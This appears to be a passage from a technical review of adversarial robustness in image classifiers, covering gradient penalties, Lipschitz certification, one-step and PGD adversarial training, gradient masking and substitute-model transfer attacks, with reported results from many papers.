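Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, show how far the objection holds in practice. They trained one large image classifier with a gradient penalty on unaltered images only, and another with PGD adversarial training. On the original images, the input gradients of both had an average length of 0.31, compared with 28.7 for an ordinary network. The linearity error was 0.0036 for the ordinary network, 0.000019 for the penalised one and 0.000008 for the adversarially trained one.

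Penalising the slope at single points also reduced the curvature of the loss around them by a factor of nearly 200, though adversarial training reduced it more. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved the images step by step towards an adversarial example, the penalised network's gradient and curvature rose faster than those of the adversarially trained network. They suggest that the penalised network may have overfitted to the unaltered images. The problem is therefore real on this network, but smaller than the objection implies.

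### Networks with a bounded slope

A stricter reply is to bound the slope everywhere. A function is Lipschitz with constant K if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than K · d. Suppose that a network's logits have this property, with distances measured as total length. The gap between two logits can change by at most √2 · K · d (the √2 covers the case in which one logit falls while the other rises). If the correct class leads every other class by at least g, the predicted class cannot change as long as

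d < g / (√2 · K)

With a lead of 2 and K = 1, no change shorter than 1.41 can alter the answer. The formula resembles the first-order margin but uses the steepest slope anywhere instead of the slope at the image, so it gives a guarantee, or certificate, while the first-order margin is only an estimate.

The certificate holds however the attacker made the input, whether by a white-box attack, a substitute or a lucky guess, so it is the only form of the defence whose protection against substitute attacks needs no further test. Silva and Najafirad (2020) contrast certified methods with adversarial training in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*. Any attack used in training gives a lower bound on the worst loss, since a better attack may exist, whereas a certified method calculates an upper bound.

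Finding a small Lipschitz constant K is difficult. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this research, notes that networks built from standard layers are all Lipschitz, except those with attention layers, the main component of transformers. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K, but it is usually far too large. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the product is 1,024, even if no input reaches the worst case in all ten. Overestimating K shrinks the certified distance by the same factor.

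Researchers therefore design the layers so that none of them can increase a distance. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and shift parts of the image sideways instead of applying convolutions. This let them scale the approach to networks with one to two billion parameters. They report the best clean accuracy and certified accuracy (the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate) among Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. On the full ImageNet, they raised certified accuracy at a distance of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks.

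A distance of 1 is small for an ImageNet image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a change of total length 1, spread evenly, moves each value by about two thirds of one brightness step of 1/255. An FGSM change of 4/255 per value has a length of about 6. A certificate at distance 1 therefore rules out all attacks up to that length, but it does not cover most of the substitute attacks in the literature, which use budgets of 4/255 to 16/255.

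The main alternative is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common class. The larger that class's share, the more an attacker must change the input to alter the result. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for changes of limited total length. Smoothing works with any classifier, but its guarantee is statistical, while a Lipschitz certificate is deterministic and takes a single run of the network.

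### Four networks attacked with each other's examples

Most of the evidence on uncertified penalties comes from direct attacks. Ross and Doshi-Velez ran the comparison most relevant to the substitute attack. They trained the same small convolutional network in four ways: with no defence, with defensive distillation at T = 50, with adversarial training on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3, and with double backpropagation. They did this on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). They then made FGSM examples on each network over a range of perturbation sizes and tested all four networks on each set of examples.

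The regularised networks were robust to examples made on the undefended, distilled and adversarially trained networks, on all three datasets. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better for ε up to 0.3, the perturbation size used in that training. At larger ε, the regularised networks generally did best.

The distilled networks did no better than the undefended ones and often did worse. On MNIST and notMNIST, FGSM examples made on a distilled network did not fool any network, because its gradients had vanished and the perturbed images were usually identical to the originals. Examples made on any other network readily fooled the distilled one. Ross and Doshi-Velez also used a targeted version of FGSM, which steps towards a chosen wrong class. The distilled networks' gradients did not vanish for that loss, and the networks were as vulnerable as the others. The regularised networks still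 resisted transferred examples under the targeted attack.

The regularised networks were much more vulnerable when the attacker used their own gradients, and examples made on them fooled all the other networks about equally well. This vulnerability suggests that the penalty doesn't mask gradients, since masking would have made the white-box attack weaker than the transfer attack. But the networks may resist other networks' examples more because they are vulnerable in different directions from the substitute than because they have a larger margin. If so, a substitute with more similar vulnerable directions would produce examples that fool them.

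Several features of the experiment favour the penalty. Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the λ that did best against transferred FGSM examples on a validation set, provided that clean accuracy stayed within 97% of normal. FGSM is a single-step attack, and the attacker never averaged several substitutes. The advantage over adversarial training also appears at perturbation sizes that visibly alter an MNIST digit. However, the attacker had the target's exact architecture and training data, which should help the attack transfer.

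Combining the gradient penalty with adversarial training gave the best results on SVHN, both against direct attacks and against examples made on undefended or adversarially trained networks. The two defences also failed on different images. Their failures should have overlapped more if adversarial training were only an approximate gradient penalty, so the first-order approximation linking them is evidently poor at ε = 0.3.

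Ross and Doshi-Velez then asked how an attacker must change an image to fool a regularised network when there is no tight limit on the changes. They ran JSMA on MNIST and a many-step targeted attack on SVHN until the networks gave the wrong class, then showed 30 of the resulting images to each of 11 people, who named the two most plausible labels for each image. They counted a network's mistake as reasonable if the person listed the attacker's class or found the image unrecognisable.

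| Share of images | Undefended network | Distilled network | Regularised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: person also chose the attacker's class | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: person also chose the attacker's class | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

Some of the attacks on the regularised networks succeeded by turning one digit into another, so people misread the images too and they weren't adversarial examples. That suggests the regularised networks have a larger margin, at least on MNIST. But the study was small, and the differences between undefended and regularised networks were not quite significant (p = 0.07 and 0.08). It also used a variant of the penalty and a shorter training run, which had made the undefended networks more robust than usual.

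### Results on ImageNet

For several years gradient penalties did well on small images and poorly on large ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got one to work on ImageNet by using almost exactly the first-order formula:

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓ L‖₁

with ε = 4/255. Here σ = 0.225 converts ε to the units of the rescaled images. They trained a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, and tested it with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks from Croce and Hein that includes the black-box attack Square.

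| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| PGD adversarial training, three steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalised network, trained without adversarial examples, reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy with 63% of the computation. The gap in robust accuracy widens as the perturbation budget grows, as expected of a method that uses only the Jacobian at the unperturbed input. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

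They traced the earlier failures mainly to the ReLU, the standard unit of older networks, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the input gradient of a ReLU network also changes in jumps, which makes it hard to reduce through training. A ResNet-50 with ReLUs and the gradient penalty reached 16.94% clean and 6.82% robust accuracy. With GeLU, a smooth unit, it reached 60.34% and 30.00%, close to the 59.34% and 32.64% from adversarial training. Under adversarial training, the choice of unit changed robust accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

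This may explain some, but not all, of the weak results from earlier studies. Hoffman and colleagues used a smooth unit, the hyperbolic tangent, in their MNIST networks and ReLUs in their CIFAR-10 networks.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran one transfer test to check for gradient masking. The penalised network correctly classified 63.59% of examples made with 100-step PGD on the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% when PGD used the penalised network's own gradients. The direct attack was stronger, as it should be for a network with usable gradients. AutoAttack reduced accuracy a little further, and doubling its number of steps changed the result by only 0.02 points. These results are good evidence against masking but limited evidence about transfer, because the test used only one substitute, which was itself defended.

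Another of their measurements suggests why examples from an undefended substitute might transfer badly. The ordinary network's input gradient was largest in the flat areas of a picture (its correlation with edge strength was −0.44), while the gradients of the penalised and adversarially trained networks were largest along edges (+0.57 in both). An attacker who follows an ordinary substitute's gradient therefore puts most of the change where the penalised network is least sensitive.

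They also trained a network only to align its gradients with image edges, without limiting the size of the gradients, and it reached 35.02% robust accuracy. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' argument that a defence can work by changing which features a model uses.

### Penalties from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly changed what the penalty measures. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, penalise the logits' response only to the input value that affects them most, instead of summing over all input values. They estimate this response with random vectors, much as Hoffman and colleagues did. On CIFAR-100, accuracy after PGD rose from 11.7% without a penalty to 14.5%, compared with 13.3% for Hoffman and colleagues' penalty. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it rose from 20.2% to 23.4%.

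These gains are much smaller than the ImageNet result, and they were measured against a white-box PGD attack of only two steps, so gradient masking could explain them. Tsyganov and colleagues report no test of these classifiers on transferred examples.

*Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) includes a test against a substitute-model attack. A neural ODE replaces a stack of layers with a continuous process described by a differential equation, and the penalty encourages nearby inputs to move closer together as the process runs. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.03, the regularised model correctly classified 64.9% of images under a direct PGD attack and 89.3% of adversarial images made on an unregularised model with the same architecture. At a budget of 0.01, the figures were 94.7% and 97.0%.

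The direct attack was again stronger, which is evidence against gradient masking. But 0.03 is a tenth of the perturbation budget in the 2016 substitute tests, and misclassifying a third of the digits at that size suggests a small margin. The test also doesn't measure how often the same examples fool another unregularised model, a comparison needed to isolate the penalty's effect on transfer.

Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, returned to penalising layers one at a time. For each layer, the penalty adds up

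φ′(z_i)² · ‖W_i‖²

over the units i, where W_i is the unit's row of weights, z_i its input and φ′ the slope of its activation function. This is the sum of the squared entries of that layer's Jacobian, so the method is very close to Gu and Rigazio's. Over 960 training runs on eight datasets, average accuracy was 76.70% with the penalty and 76.27% with no regularisation. Martnishn tested it against wrong training labels and random noise, not against an attacker, and warns that the findings should not be extended to adversarial changes without further tests.

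*TransferBreaker* (2026) is the only one of these recent methods designed specifically against transfer. It concerns speech recognisers that a developer has fine-tuned from an existing base model, which an attacker may be able to use as a substitute. The paper found that adversarial recordings which caused more transcription errors also tended to move the model's internal representation further from its value for the clean recording. Its "Latent Jacobian Regularization" therefore penalises

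‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖²

where h_t is the fine-tuned model's representation of the adversarial recording and h_b the frozen base model's representation of the clean one. Using the base model as the reference gave stronger robustness than using the fine-tuned model's own clean representation.

For a small perturbation δ, a representation changes by roughly its Jacobian times δ, which gives the method its name. However, the method never computes a Jacobian. It requires an adversarial example for each training input and limits the model's sensitivity only in the directions of those examples, over a step of finite size. It is added to adversarial fine-tuning and is closer to adversarial training than to the penalty that Gu and Rigazio proposed.

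## Adversarial training with one-step attacks

Adversarial training needs a perturbed version of each training image. The cheapest way to find one is a single FGSM step, and Goodfellow and colleagues built their 2014 method on it. They minimised a mixture of two losses:

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)), y)

The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is the loss on the FGSM image with its correct label. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" set α = 0.5 as a first guess and never tuned it. Training on each batch uses one backward pass to find the input gradient, shifts every pixel by ε, and uses a second backward pass to find the weight update, so it takes about twice as much computation as usual. Each batch needs new adversarial examples because every weight update changes which perturbations increase the loss.

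On MNIST at ε = 0.25, clean error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network reached 0.782%, compared with 1.14% for the same network without adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the examples in both directions between the original and the retrained network:

| FGSM examples made on | Error of the original network | Error of the retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
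| Retrained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

The defence worked against both kinds of attack, although the retrained network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Random noise could not replace FGSM in training, as networks trained on images with noise of the same size had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on FGSM examples.

In hindsight, two results in the table look odd. Examples made on the original network damaged the retrained network slightly more than examples made on the retrained network itself, and the retrained network's examples were weak against the original. Both results would follow if training had made the network harder to attack and also a poor source of adversarial examples.

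### The 2016 substitute tests

Papernot and colleagues first tried adversarial training on Google's prediction service. Because the service could not generate adversarial examples at every training step, the researchers added many to the training data at infrequent intervals. The resulting model misclassified 8.75% of clean digits and, after six rounds of substitute training, 100% of the adversarial ones. Google's undefended model had misclassified 92% to 97% after the same number of rounds. This approximation of adversarial training therefore gave no protection, probably because the stored examples were out of date as soon as the model had learned from them.

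They then trained their own MNIST networks, generating new FGSM examples after each batch, and attacked each target with FGSM, both directly and through a substitute model.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Direct attack succeeds | Substitute attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

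Against the network trained at ε = 0.15, the substitute attack beat the direct one by about 28 percentage points at both budgets, ε = 0.3 and 0.4. The attacker who knew less about the network did better, which is a sign of gradient masking. Against the network trained at 0.3, both attacks failed at 0.3, and at 0.4 the direct attack was almost three times as successful as the substitute one. They concluded from this contrast that only training on large perturbations works. But the comparison is uneven, because the first network faced perturbations at least twice as large as those in its training, and they did not report a test of it at 0.15.

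The results at 0.3 also don't show that the second network is safe. Both attacks took only one step, so the table has no results for multi-step attacks. A direct success rate of 0.91% could come from a truly robust network or from one whose gradient gave FGSM a poor attack direction.

MNIST is also an unusually easy dataset to defend. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, note that more than 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to black or white therefore removes nearly all of a perturbation of up to 0.3. They added this rounding to an ordinary network, and a white-box multi-step attack raised its error to at most 11.4%. When they rotated the digits by 20 degrees before the attack, accuracy fell to 65% for both this network and one that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD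 examples. A network trained at ε = 0.3 may simply have learned to round, which does not help with photographs.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained five small MNIST networks on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3, the setting that had looked safe in 2016. The table lists the networks' error rates under FGSM, under FGSM after a small random step, and under the most damaging set of FGSM examples made on another, undefended network.

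| Defended network | Direct FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | Best transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| Convolutional, tanh | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| Convolutional, ReLU, larger filters | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a fifth of the input pixels dropped at random in training | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Fully connected | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

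Transferred examples did more damage than direct ones to four of the five networks, in one case eight times as much. The low transfer rate reported in 2016 therefore depended on the network and substitute used, and a larger training budget does not by itself prevent masking. In the remaining network, random deletion of pixels varied the examples seen in training. Tramèr and colleagues think this had much the same effect as adding examples from other models.

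### How the loss surface bends

One-step training can go wrong because the attack is computed from the network being trained. Tramèr and colleagues note that the training loss can be low either because no image within the budget has a high loss, as intended, or because high-loss images exist but the input gradient does not point towards them, so FGSM misses them. Nothing in gradient descent favours the first outcome over the second.

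A small calculation shows how little has to change. Suppose that the correct class leads its nearest rival by a gap of 2, and that an attacker moves the pixels by t each, in a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses, so that the gap becomes

g(t) = 2 − 10t

The slope is −10, so FGSM with ε = 0.3 moves to t = 0.3, where the gap is −1 and the network is wrong. Now let training add a ripple:

g(t) = 2 − 10t + 0.2 · sin(100t)

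The ripple never changes the gap by more than 0.2, so the decision boundary stays close to t = 0.2. But at t = 0 the slope is now −10 + 20 = +10, so FGSM moves in the wrong direction, to t = −0.3, where the gap is 5.2 and the loss is close to zero. An attacker whose substitute lacks the ripple still moves to t = 0.3, where the gap is −1.2, and succeeds.

Defensive distillation masks gradients by flattening the loss surface, whereas one-step adversarial training makes them less informative. Tramèr and colleagues found that an Inception v3 ImageNet classifier trained this way had longer input gradients on average than the ordinary version (0.17 against 0.10). A one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach on the ordinary network, but 7% on the defended one. Plots of the defended network's loss showed sharp curvature close to the image.

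The curvature develops during training. According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM at first raises the loss about as much as PGD does, but the two increases start to differ once the network begins to mask its gradients.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained the defended Inception model in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, the first paper to use adversarial training on ImageNet. They replaced half of each batch with one-step adversarial examples, choosing ε at random for each image up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Adversarial training raised accuracy on one-step examples at the largest ε from 29.5% to 73.9%. Against a multi-step attack that pushed images towards the least likely class, accuracy was only 1.5%, hardly better than the undefended network's 0.7%.

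Kurakin and colleagues did not think the model's vulnerability to the multi-step attack mattered much for black-box attacks, because that attack's examples rarely transferred. Between ordinary networks, at most 15% of them did, compared with about half of the FGSM examples, which the model resisted. They concluded that the model had indirect robustness against black-box attackers. Their argument assumes that a network which resists its own one-step examples will also resist those made on other networks.

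Tramèr and colleagues tested that assumption and found it false. They ran one-step attacks towards the least likely class, at a budget of 16/256, on Kurakin and colleagues' model and on Inception ResNet v2, a second network that they trained in the same way.

| Network | Clean error | Direct attack | Random step first | Best transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 43.8% |
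| Inception v3, defended | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 38.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, defended | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 31.0% |

One-step adversarial training removed at least nine tenths of the errors added by the direct attack, but only between a third and two fifths of those added by transferred examples. It therefore gives some protection against substitute-model attacks, but much less than a direct test suggests.

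The "random step" column shows that the masking was fragile. The attacker uses half of the perturbation budget on a random change, then takes the gradient at the new point. In the rippled example, the slope has the wrong sign at the image itself but the right sign at about two thirds of all starting points. On the defended Inception v3, a random first step caused a higher error rate than a first step along the gradient (64.8% against 58.3%), so the gradient at the image was less useful than a random direction.

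An MNIST network trained on these randomised examples classified over 90% of them correctly, but only 18.0% of examples generated by PGD with 20 steps. Tramèr and colleagues instead proposed training partly on examples generated from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the defended network cannot distort.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained a model on FGSM examples and found, strangely, that it classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean ImageNet images and 87% to 89% on FGSM images at perturbation budgets of 4 to 16 brightness steps.

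"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" reported that a model trained on FGSM examples can classify them more accurately than clean images, an effect it called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the perturbation is so simple and predictable that the model can learn to infer the label from it. The paper also found a small effect in the 2014 MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues, with 79 leaked labels in 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3. Making the examples without the true label, for instance by using the class the model itself predicts, removed the effect in the paper's experiments, as did using multi-step attacks.

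However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports accuracy rising under attack in networks whose training examples did not use the true label. For small budgets, a step along the gradient slightly lowered the loss. Similarly, in the rippled example, FGSM raises the correct class's lead from 2 to 5.2 without any label leaking. Rising accuracy under attack therefore probably comes from both effects, and avoiding the true label prevents only label leaking.

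### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can also appear suddenly during one-step training, when accuracy under PGD drops to about zero while the network still resists FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this collapse catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their plain FGSM training ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD.

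Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run. Around the 23rd epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. To see what had changed, they measured the gradient alignment:

cos( ∇ₓ L(x), ∇ₓ L(x + η) )

where η is a random change within the budget. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear around the image, in which case FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly, and close to 0 if the gradient at a nearby point has nothing to do with the gradient at the image. It fell sharply at the moment of collapse. Depth isn't necessary for this: they produced the same failure in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters.

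Wong and colleagues remedied this by starting from a random point within the budget, taking one step of 10/255 and clipping the result to the budget. This gave 46.06% accuracy under PGD after 12 minutes of training, compared with 50.69% after 69 minutes for seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups. The method was sensitive to step size, though, and the collapse returned at 16/255.

Later work showed that the random start mostly postpones the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy at 10/255 was still 0%. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that, in longer runs, the random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

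The randomness itself seems not to matter. With a step of α from a random start, the typical length of the final perturbation, as a fraction of FGSM's, is at most

√( −α³/(6ε³) + α²/(2ε²) + 1/3 )

which is 0.89 at α = 1.25ε. The method therefore trains on perturbations about as long as those of plain FGSM at 7/255, and a shorter step suffers less from curvature. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried plain FGSM with a step of 7/255, stopping training early, and reached 45.35% accuracy, against 45.60% with the random start.

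Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises low gradient alignment. It is similar to the Jacobian penalties, but it limits how fast the gradient changes direction instead of how large it is. It also prevented the collapse at larger budgets, but it is slow.

### Remedies in 2025 and 2026

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, before the collapse, FGSM starts to lower the loss on a few training examples instead of raising it. The proposed remedy, AAER, penalises these abnormal examples. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. In this comparison, the training perturbation is the trigger.

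*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods under identical conditions, with three runs each. Some of its CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 are below, with accuracy measured under AutoAttack and spread given as the standard deviation between runs.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Spread | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 0.30 | 1,996 s |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% | 5.33 | 1,902 s |
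| ELLE, which penalises departures from linearity | 32.46% | 25.27 | 2,943 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 0.62 | 5,612 s |
| LIET, which removes label information from the attack | 49.99% | 0.15 | 2,605 s |
| Multi-step training with averaged weights | 50.49% | 0.15 | 7,027 s |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, which is usually one from before the collapse. The best one-step methods now come within about half a point of multi-step training in less than half the training time. Others are still unreliable. ELLE's spread of 25 points means that it did well in some runs and collapsed in others, and AAER had a spread of 11.65 around an average of 8.74% on TinyImageNet. Results also vary between datasets. NuAT was the best fast method on CIFAR-10 with 50.10%, but it fell to 10.20% on TinyImageNet, where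 LIET reached 19.88%.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the collapse, using weights saved every few dozen batches during plain FGSM runs. The collapse took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. Between two saved copies 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under three-step PGD was then 86%, so a developer who tested only with a weak attack would see an improvement.

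Pan also interpolated linearly from weights averaged over recent training, which were still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along this path, but robustness fell by about 70% or more. The training loss therefore does not push the network back towards robust weights once it has drifted.

After every epoch, Pan checks accuracy under PGD on held-out images and, if it is more than 8 points below its best value, replaces the current weights with the averaged weights. Pan's base method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without this check, but in none of four runs with it. Average robust accuracy with the check was 50.45%, about the same as with multi-step training.

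Pan calculates that four successes are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. The method is also sensitive to the threshold. One run recovered with a threshold of 8 points but collapsed to 7.94% robust accuracy with a threshold of 10. The reset cannot recover plain FGSM training, because the average drifts with the weights. In one case, the base method collapsed while its PGD accuracy on held-out images stayed high, so the check would have missed the collapse.

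Pan and Yao's benchmark and Pan's later study both used PGD, AutoAttack and one further direct attack, but neither tested examples transferred from a substitute model. On Pan's final networks, the gradient-free Square attack in AutoAttack found no errors that the gradient attacks had missed. This is good evidence against gradient masking, so transferred examples at the same perturbation budget would probably reduce these networks' accuracy less than the direct attacks did. We can't conclude the same for networks from the less stable methods. SSAT, another one-step method in the benchmark, had 51.46% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 38.33% under AutoAttack. This 13-point gap suggests that its gradients still mislead attacks that rely on them.

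## Adversarial training with multi-step attacks

One-step adversarial training fails when the network learns to make the single gradient step produce weak adversarial examples. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained against projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack that is much harder to weaken in this way. The leading defended classifiers still build on their method.

### The min-max objective

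Mądry and colleagues began with a statement of what a defended network should achieve:

min_θ E [ max_{|δ_i| ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is an attack. For an image x with correct label y, it searches for the change δ that raises the loss most while moving no pixel by more than ε. The outer part is the defence, which sets the weights θ to minimise the average of this worst-case loss over the data (E).

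This objective is appealing because it isn't tied to any particular attack. If the worst-case cross-entropy loss for an image is below 0.69, the network gives the correct class a probability above 50% for every perturbed version of that image within the budget. No attack within the budget could then make the network misclassify the image, whether it used the network's own gradients, a substitute model or random perturbations.

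Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack to approximate it. FGSM gives the crudest approximation because it treats the loss as linear, and PGD gives a better one.

One step of the training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Run PGD from that point for a fixed number of steps.
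4. Compute the loss on the resulting images with the correct labels, and update the weights to lower it.

Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and forty steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST. Each step needs its own backward pass, so a CIFAR-10 batch takes eight backward passes instead of the one needed in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues trained only on adversarial images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues mixed clean and adversarial losses.

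Step 4 treats the adversarial images as fixed, although they depend on the weights it is about to change. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies this. If δ is already the worst possible change, adjusting it slightly gains the attacker nothing to first order, so only the direct effect of the weights on the loss matters. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD. Mądry and colleagues argued that the weight update still lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, and in their experiments the loss on adversarial images fell steadily during training.

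### Why a stronger attack leaves less room for masking

The ripple in the previous section's example, where the correct class's lead was g(t) = 2 − 10t + 0.2 · sin(100t), can defeat PGD as well as FGSM. If PGD starts at the image and takes small steps, it moves backwards into a dip in g at about t = −0.01 and stays there, where the network still classifies the image correctly.

But PGD training starts from a random point. About a sixth of the range from −0.3 to 0.3 lies above roughly t = 0.2, and from any start there the small steps end at a point the network misclassifies. Training draws a new random start for each image every epoch, so the chance of missing the weakness for twenty epochs is under 3%. Once PGD finds the weakness, training updates the weights to reduce it.

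A one-dimensional example overstates the benefit of a random start, because in a real image a random point moves only a little along any particular direction. PGD's behaviour on real networks is better evidence. When Mądry and colleagues started it from many random points, the runs ended at similar losses, even though the end points were far apart and lay in nearly perpendicular directions from the image. Even 100,000 runs on one image produced no extreme outliers. If much worse adversarial examples existed in places that PGD rarely reaches, some of the runs should have found them.

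On CIFAR-10, a wide network trained on one-step FGSM examples classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but 0.0% of PGD images. The same architecture trained on PGD examples classified 56.1% of FGSM images and 45.8% of 20-step PGD images correctly. The PGD-trained network's lower accuracy on the weak attack and much higher accuracy on the strong one are what a defence without much masking should produce.

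The 2017 figure has also held up. On RobustBench, the CIFAR-10 network credited to Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than two points below their estimate.

### Larger networks and lower clean accuracy

Training on PGD examples requires more network capacity than ordinary training. The decision boundary must avoid a whole box around each image instead of a single point, so it needs a more complicated shape. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks on PGD examples, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks had worked.

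| CIFAR-10 network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Ten times wider | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Ten times wider | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The extra width added only about two points of robust accuracy but eight points of clean accuracy. The defended wide network still made more than twice as many errors on ordinary photographs as the undefended one. This fits the argument of Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary networks rely partly on patterns that are useful but fragile, since a network that can't use those patterns has less information for classifying images.

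On MNIST, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.8%. Mądry and colleagues inspected the network's first layer and found that it had learned a shortcut, using only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter rescales the image and cuts off everything below a threshold, so a dark pixel stays dark however the attacker shifts it within the budget. This resembles the rounding trick that Tramèr and colleagues warned about. When Mądry and colleagues built the same tricks into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made it misclassify every test image.

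### The original transfer tests

Mądry and colleagues tested their networks on adversarial examples from several other models. The table gives the accuracy of the PGD-trained target under the most damaging attack they ran from each source model.

| Where the attacker made the examples | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (unaltered images) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| On the target itself | 89.3% | 45.8% |
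| On an independent copy, trained the same way | 95.7% | 64.2% |
| On a network with a different architecture | 95.4% | not reported |
| On the same architecture after ordinary training | not reported | 85.6% |

With one small exception, the substitute attacks were weaker than the direct ones on both datasets, as they should be without gradient masking. On MNIST, FGSM examples from the substitute with a different architecture left the target with 95.4% accuracy, compared with 95.6% under direct FGSM, a difference of about twenty images. This is not a worrying sign, since direct PGD reduced accuracy far more than either.

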